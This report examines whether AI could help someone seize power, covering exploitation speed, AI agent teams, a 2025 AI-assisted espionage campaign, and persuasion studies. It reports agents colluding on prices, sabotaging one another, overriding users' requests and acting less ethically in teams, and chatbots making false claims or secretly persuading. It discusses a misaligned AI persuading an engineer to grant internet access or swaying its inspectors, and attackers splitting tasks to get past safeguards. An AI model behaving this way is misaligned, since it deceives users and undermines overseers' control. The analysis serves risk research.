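More careful reports may also help. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, which has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. KIberblick credits checking every finding and sending proof with it. Both programmes sent an average of about eight reports per project, so that number does not explain the difference. But KIberblick reported its figures itself, and it may have chosen projects with more time to respond.

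### What happens after the patch

Open-source code often reaches its users through several other organisations, which have to pass on each patch. Michał Górny, who prepares software for the Gentoo version of the Linux operating system, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that projects often release a security fix together with new features or changes to how their code works. Anyone whose software relies on that code may then have to rewrite part of their own before they can safely install the fix. Górny has also released pointless updates only because automatic scanners wrongly reported Gentoo's packages as vulnerable.

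Sometimes the fix never reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a flaw in the version they are working on but not in the version people use. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to spot. They are dangerous because an attacker can work out from the public fix what was wrong with the old code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. Keeping a flaw secret until everyone is ready then offers less protection, and projects have to release patches faster.

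Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Reports of serious flaws stay private. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the publicly reported flaws, but he considers it necessary because the main maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage.

### Were attackers already getting faster?

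The time available to patch a flaw depends on how quickly attackers act. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes an annual report that is one of the most widely cited sources on this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises Mandiant's findings from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before one criminal group hands access to another | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
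| Median time an intruder remains undetected | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |
| Estimated average time from a patch to the first attack on the flaw | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days |

Mandiant attributes the fall to 22 seconds to a change in how criminal groups work together. One group breaks into a computer, often with a malicious advertisement, and another uses the access for something more profitable, such as locking the victim's files and demanding a ransom. The first group used to find a buyer after the break-in. Now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which leaves almost nothing to hand over. Criminals could make this arrangement without AI, so the fall is not necessarily a sign of automation.

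Defenders may also have longer than 22 seconds to react. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. Hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

Intrusions went undetected for longer largely because of spies and North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Half of the intrusions in each category went unnoticed for at least 122 days. These intruders gained from patience and concealment, not speed. Meanwhile, the share of organisations that first noticed an intrusion themselves, rather than hearing about it from outsiders, rose from 43% to 52%.

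A negative time to exploit means that, on average, attacks began before a patch existed. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. It fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024, when AI was much worse at hacking than it is now. Faster patching cannot prevent an attack that starts before anyone but the attacker knows about the flaw, but finding the flaw first can. This is the main argument for searches such as Glasswing's, despite the backlog they create.

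Mandiant concluded that the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from human error and poorly run systems, and that it was not a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. It also found attackers using AI, including some malicious programs that queried a language model during an attack to avoid detection.

### Attacks in 2026

Mandiant's data end before Glasswing began, and AI has a larger role in newer figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. According to Markovic, the number of flaws published each month had doubled in 2026.

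Attackers often exploit flaws soon after they are disclosed. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), which covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026, puts the share at 36% within a day and 63% within a week. The two companies monitor different computers, so the higher figure for the later period does not prove that attackers sped up. Neither source separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

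A campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated provides clearer evidence. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. On 31 August, the agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and obtained a list of targets. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting with an empty workspace. The main campaign began the next morning, and the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total they compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

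The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, so no AI company could have stopped the campaign by closing an account. A school's IT staff could do nothing useful in those 26 seconds, but they could have responded in the five days after the flaws became public.

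## Can AI plan and coordinate large operations better than human organisations?

The agents in the print-management campaign had little to coordinate, because breaking into one school did not depend on having broken into another. Larger operations are harder to coordinate because their parts depend on one another. Teams of AI agents have finished some projects of this kind in far less time than people expected to need, but mostly where a computer could check each part. There is much weaker evidence that they can do the same for work that nobody can check until it succeeds or fails.

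### Why coordination is expensive

People in a large organisation spend much of their time finding out what the others are doing. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 contains almost half a million. Managers and fixed roles make most of these conversations unnecessary, but information then passes through several people and some of it gets lost. New staff need training, and everyone has interests of their own. For example, a department head may exaggerate a problem to protect the department's budget.

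Secret operations can also leak. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance per year of giving it away (an invented figure). The chance of a leak within a year is then about 10% with 10 members, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. Conspirators therefore tell as few people as possible, which limits how much work they can do.

Some of these difficulties shrink when the workers are copies of one AI model. A company trains the model once, and every copy starts with the same skills. Copies have no careers to protect. They would probably also behave alike when given a secret to keep, so adding more copies would not raise the chance of a leak the way adding people does. This helps a plotter only if the model would take part, because a model that tended to report plots would have thousands of chances to do so. Agents also leave written records of their instructions and messages, which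 the company running them can often read.

Copies of an AI model still have to communicate, because one copy doesn't automatically have access to what another has read or done during its task. Epoch AI expects agents to work in parallel increasingly often as their tasks get longer. It notes that they need to avoid interfering with one another's work and that they do better when they share what they have learned.

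### When every worker makes the same mistake

Copies also bring problems that are less common in human teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on the same model made the same choices, even when they had many options. In one, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a program. In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. A thousand copies may all misjudge a situation at once, whereas a person who misjudges it may have a colleague who sees it differently.

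Groups of agents can also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong decision, and gave the facts that pointed to the right one only to individual agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. Human committees make the same mistake, and building a group from copies of one model does not prevent it.

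False information can also mislead agents. When one of four sources lied to an agent choosing between routes, the weaker models kept trusting that source and chose worse as it lied more often, while Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy. Agents can protect their team by checking one another's work, but this takes up some of the time that the extra agents save.

### Two enormous proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that large AI teams can overcome these problems. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians later set out to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and expected this to take years.

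Dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem.

Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Each agent could see from the map which pieces were ready to work on, without asking the others.

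In November, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as much text as the original agents. However, it had a considerable head start because Anthropic supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had already proved.

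The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into Lean in 24 days.

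| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Occasional priorities from a researcher |
| Fermat again, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | Supplied statements and 47 proved lemmas, then no steering |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

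For comparison, 15 people spent six years on a computer-checked proof of a single theorem within the classification, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet. Mathematicians have better tools now, but that can explain at most a small part of the difference.

The agents did not have to invent the overall plan, though. The Fermat team followed a published version of Wiles's argument. Axiom's agents started from a blueprint, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. The project also had to resolve 34 notable problems with the published proof. These projects are therefore better evidence that AI teams can carry out an enormous plan than that they can devise one.

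In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). A single agent would take about a century to work the same total number of hours.

### Why a proof checker makes coordination easy

Once Lean has accepted a theorem, every other agent can use it without understanding the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. An agent that makes a mistake usually finds out at once, before anyone else relies on the result. The agents' proofs fit together because each theorem's statement specifies exactly what the other proofs may assume.

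The Fermat agents reviewed one another's statements because Lean can't determine which statements are worth proving and doesn't flag false ones before agents waste time on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to use the lemma in a proof.

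A controlled experiment suggests that checks of this kind also matter outside mathematics. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could share their findings with the same number working separately. The agents played unfamiliar computer games without instructions, but could see when they had completed a level. Teams of five solved 8% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. In one game, all 64 agents that played alone failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

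Sharing did not always help. When each agent could do only a little work, separate agents did better, because teams spent too much of their effort coordinating. On computing tasks where it was hard to tell whether a partial solution was good, pairs of agents did no better than two working separately. Park and colleagues conclude that communication is most useful when agents can verify progress and have enough computing power to build on it.

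Most large operations have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A company cannot be sure that customers will want a product until it goes on sale, and someone planning to seize power cannot check whether a general will stay loyal without risking exposure. Secret operations are especially hard to check because a realistic test may alert the people the plan is meant to surprise.

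### Where AI teams still struggle

Software is easier to check than most work, but harder to check than a proof. A team of 16 AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, in nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the compiler could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test with a clear result.

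Agents did much worse when Anthropic asked them to build an online fantasy game, whose quality was partly a matter of taste. Teams of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, but every game was slow, confusing and hard to learn. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The older models wrote hundreds of changes that conflicted with one another and never became part of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely having agents work on the same files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still combined most of its work.

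Two agents can do worse than one. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent writing both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misunderstood each other's plans. Those models are more than a year old, and the November Fermat project shows how much agents' teamwork has since improved on suitable tasks.

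Newer models still have difficulty with conflicting interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group got worse results when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other people's requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, much as they help people.

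A criminal group or a government could avoid many of these conflicts by giving all its agents the same orders, but this wouldn't work if the agents belonged to many different owners.

### Can AI see further ahead?

Planning well requires predicting the consequences of choices, and AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best people. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to both people and AI.

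In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems were statistically tied. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, reports that the forecasters led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

Forecasting skill could help someone decide when to act or which of several plans to choose. But forecasting contests supply the questions, whereas a planner has to think of the possible actions. Knowing a plan's chance of success also doesn't raise that chance. If a plan has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, it succeeds only 35% of the time, even if the planner forecast every step accurately.

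An opponent makes planning harder still. Police who learn of a plot will respond to it, whereas an election forecast rarely affects the election. The planner has to predict how the police will react, what they expect the planner to do next, and so on. The police can use the same forecasting systems, so better forecasting does not necessarily favour the plotters.

Strategy games test this ability more directly. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which people negotiate alliances and often betray them, in an anonymous online league. It finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Newer models can also work out unfamiliar games, and Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now does well on the games that most of their agents failed at. But a game has fixed rules and can be replayed after a loss, while someone attempting a coup probably gets one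 try.

AI has done less well in tests closer to real work. The fantasy games failed, and the six recent models in Epoch's trial tended to rely on their first attempts. The Fermat agents were also poor at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, which they finished that evening. They had expected another part to take weeks, but one agent completed it in two hours and sixteen minutes. These overestimates did no harm in mathematics, but an operation whose parts had to happen together would need better timing. They could also mislead people who relied on an AI's own estimates to decide how soon they had to respond.

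### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies, with people and the AI dividing the work. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the practical work of the intrusions. People still set the aims, chose the targets and made the most important decisions. They stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve a move from studying a target to attacking it. If people had previously done all the practical work, and their remaining share took as long as before, the same number of operators could run five to ten times as many attacks.

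Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had discovered. Its operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Today's models are much more capable, so people may now need to do a smaller share of the work.

The campaign also shows that agents don't have to share the aims of the people they work for. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other copies. Human conspirators do the same when they tell each member only what that member needs to know, but people may talk to one another and work out the rest. An agent that sees only one small task is less able to do this.

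Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. The group was exposed because, unlike the attacker in the print-management campaign, it depended on a company that could watch how customers used its model.

### Would separate AI systems work together against people?

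Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate with one another against humanity. To do so, they would need the ability to coordinate, a tendency to do it against people's wishes, and an opportunity, and each of these requires separate evidence.

The mathematical projects show that copies can work together openly on a task people gave them. Experiments on collusion suggest that they can also cooperate in ways their users might not want. Anthropic had between three and eight agents run competing shops in a simulated market, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that could not send messages still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Blocking communication may therefore not prevent collusion if agents can see what the others do.

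The shopkeepers colluded at their customers' expense because it served the goal they had been given. They did not form an alliance of AIs against people. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and nobody told them about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out.

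When agents running the same model had conflicting instructions, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to make the agents allies. The skill that lets newer models make peace could also help them work together against their users, but in many of the truces the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene, which suggests they were not conspiring.

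Teams of AI agents may still behave worse than their members do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied groups of agents that work towards a common goal, which they call AI organisations. The newsletter theslowai reports that across 12 simulated business scenarios, the teams did better on the business goal than single agents but worse on ethics, although each agent had passed Anthropic's alignment tests on its own. A company that tests its agents only one at a time could miss this. The result is only weak evidence about whether agents would try to take power, because acting unethically to please an employer is very different from pursuing a hidden aim.

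For now, people control much of AI agents' opportunity to coordinate. In the November Fermat project, no agent had internet access, an automatic filter checked every command before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed everything the team did. Agents that belong to different companies and meet in a market or a shared workspace have no common overseer who could impose such controls. Anthropic thinks agents could plausibly interact with one another more than people do before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well.

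## Is AI more persuasive than people, and why?

In text conversations lasting about 15 minutes, AI now changes people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, largely because it can write much more in that time. Outside experiments, where most people never start such a conversation, it has had much less visible effect.

Someone preparing to seize power might need to persuade millions of voters, or only one official who can unlock a building. Almost all the research is about the public's political opinions, so it is a better guide to persuading voters than to persuading the official.

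### Champion debaters against chatbots

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as how much further opinions moved than in the control group.

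The researchers tried to make the human persuaders hard to beat. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

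| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, moved them by an estimated 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

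During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to one of them increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

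AI may have less influence when more money is at stake. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Advising is different from fundraising, however, so the size of the prize may not explain the result.

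### Was it the length and speed of the messages?

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI models' messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether writing more, faster, explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, with an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per message. The restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and tied with the coached debaters.

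The advantage over the best human persuaders therefore came from throughput. The test changed message length and response speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Perhaps a long message would have worked just as well after a 90-second wait.

The restriction also made AI seem more human, which may have made it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI, but the researchers told some participants it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. If the slower AI in the debating experiment passed for a person more often, participants may have resisted it more.

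Human persuaders were also not allowed to paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, though a campaign worker with a file of ready answers could do both.

Even if AI were only as persuasive as champion debaters, it would be useful to someone running a large campaign, because champion debaters are scarce and AI can hold many conversations at once. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 130 people working full-time for a year.

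### Many facts, not all of them true

Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

More claims might persuade better for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

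*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study published in *Science* in December 2025, supports this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people in Britain, giving the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

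Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points, even when the model knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a generic one. Someone who wanted to persuade the public would therefore gain little from stealing personal data, and strict privacy laws would do little to stop them. Argyle's team also found that conversation was little more persuasive than a written message, but the much larger British study found it 41 to 52% more persuasive.

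The British study also found that models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

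The false claims do not seem to explain why AI was persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that produces as many claims as it can may run out of true ones. In the debating experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

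A persuader with a reasonable case therefore has little reason to lie, but AI can also persuade people when its case is bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. It became much worse at promoting the theories when its instructions required accuracy, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

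These safeguards depend on who controls the model. In the study published in *Science*, researchers had a small model that anyone can download draft at least 12 versions of each reply. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the version most likely to persuade. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the leading models of its time. A group with modest resources could do the same without requiring the model to be truthful.

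### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Political campaigns rarely send champion debaters to talk to voters, so advertisements are a more realistic comparison for AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven AI models in two experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI moved opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by an estimated 5.9, though the advertisement figure comes from an earlier experiment.

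These numbers look larger than those from the debating experiments partly because they measure something different, which is how many people switched between supporting a policy and not supporting it. Someone close to the dividing line can switch after a small change of opinion. AI also had more time in this comparison, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven exchanges.

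Opinions of politicians seem harder to change than opinions of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that conversations with AI lasting about six minutes moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That was still considerably more than advertisements usually achieve.

Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide facts as the earlier research but, unlike that research, found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11. Conversations with many sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed more in conversations where the AI suggested doing something, such as calling a representative, and less in those where it argued against the person's views. However, AI may suggest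 action mainly to people who already seem convinced.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In the second of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the typical conversation contained 757 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, so participants may have received plenty of evidence whichever instruction the chatbot followed. More evidence beyond that may not have helped, or may have become tiresome. The evidence that throughput gives AI its lead over people is stronger than the evidence that its use of facts does, because instructing a model to use facts can also change many other things about what it writes.

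### How long do the effects last?

Most of the change in opinion disappears within a few months. In the study published in *Science*, 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the debating experiments rated the proposals again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

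Someone whose plan relies on public support for a year would need to keep persuading people, unlike someone who only wants to influence a vote next week. An AI that people use every day could try to keep persuading them without their noticing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

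The secret persuader had to wait for people to raise the subject, and most people probably do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An AI that kept bringing it up would risk giving itself away. The experiment suggests that repeated contact does not easily make up for the lack of a willing listener. But if a company secretly did this to 100 million users, an effect of 1 percentage point would be a million people, enough to decide a close election.

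### Will people talk to a persuasive AI?

A message can persuade people only if they receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) studies these two steps separately. Experiments mostly measure acceptance, because researchers pay participants to take part in the conversation.

Getting people to take part without payment is much harder. During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns tried using AI to text with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. A Huxiu article about AI persuasion reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

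Low response rates greatly reduce the effect on the public as a whole. If a campaign texted a million people and 1.7% replied, it would have 17,000 conversations. Even if each were as persuasive as the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, only about 3,600 people would change their minds, or 0.36% of those texted. A rival whose messages were half as persuasive but reached four times as many people would change twice as many minds.

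The cost of finding listeners also removes much of AI's price advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate from Chen, Kalla and their colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. Although the AI conversation itself costs almost nothing, using AI therefore cuts the total cost by only a quarter to a half.

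Tadepalli also points to the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements also don't test how well AI persuades in conversation. Foreign influence operations that use AI have also often struggled to find an audience.

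Public dislike of AI campaigning may make people harder to reach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People thought contact by an AI was less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a person, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to campaigners who openly tried to persuade rather than just inform them.

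Even people who dislike the idea of AI campaigning may be more open to an AI than to a person once a conversation or message has begun. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing argument if they thought it came from an AI. This fits Tomaino's finding that people argue back less.

Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may protect them better than telling them it is an AI. In the experiments on presidential candidates, participants knew they were talking to an AI and it still changed their views, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that AI was less persuasive when its intention to persuade was disclosed. One form of disclosure reduced the effect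 by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. Someone using AI for a secret purpose would not give such a warning.

### Persuading a few key people

Many plans depend more on help from particular people than on public support. The thieves in the earlier bank example need only one employee to approve a transfer, and a misaligned AI might need one engineer to give it internet access. Reaching such a person may be easy. An engineer who works with an AI all day already reads its messages, and an official who uses one for advice may ask it about the decision its plan depends on. The experiment with the secretly persuasive chatbot may understate this danger, because at work the subject would come up every day.

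Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might influence the people who inspect it. Its speed would help, since an inspector who receives dozens of claims in a few minutes cannot check them all. Making its messages shorter and slower might help the inspector. In the debating experiments, limiting AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%.

In other ways, key people should be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments. Helping with a crime could mean prison, a risk people don't take when they change their opinion of a policy. Bank staff and inspectors can also expect attempts to deceive them, and they can ask a colleague before acting. The experiments involved strangers, so AI might not have the same advantage over a friend or colleague whom the person already trusts. Its advantage might also be smaller in a face-to-face meeting,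 where it couldn't deliver 300 words in a second.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the person has to act only once. Thieves who persuade an employee to transfer money don't care whether he regrets it a week later. But a general who had promised to support a coup would have to stay persuaded until it happened, even if he talked to people who opposed it.

The plan's chance of success also depends on how many people it needs. If it needs five particular officials and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 3%. If it needs any one of 50 officials and each independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 92%.

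But people who refuse may report the attempt. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 20% chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it (these numbers are invented). A plotter who approaches officials one at a time from a large pool would have a 20% chance of finding a helper before someone reports the plot. If AI doubled the chance of agreement to 10% and the chance of a report stayed the same, the plotter's chance of finding a helper first would rise to 33%.

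An AI could also approach all 50 officials at once. It would probably find a helper, but at least one official would almost certainly report it. The plot would then depend on whether the helper could act before anyone followed up on the report.

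## Do AI-run disinformation campaigns outrun detection and correction?

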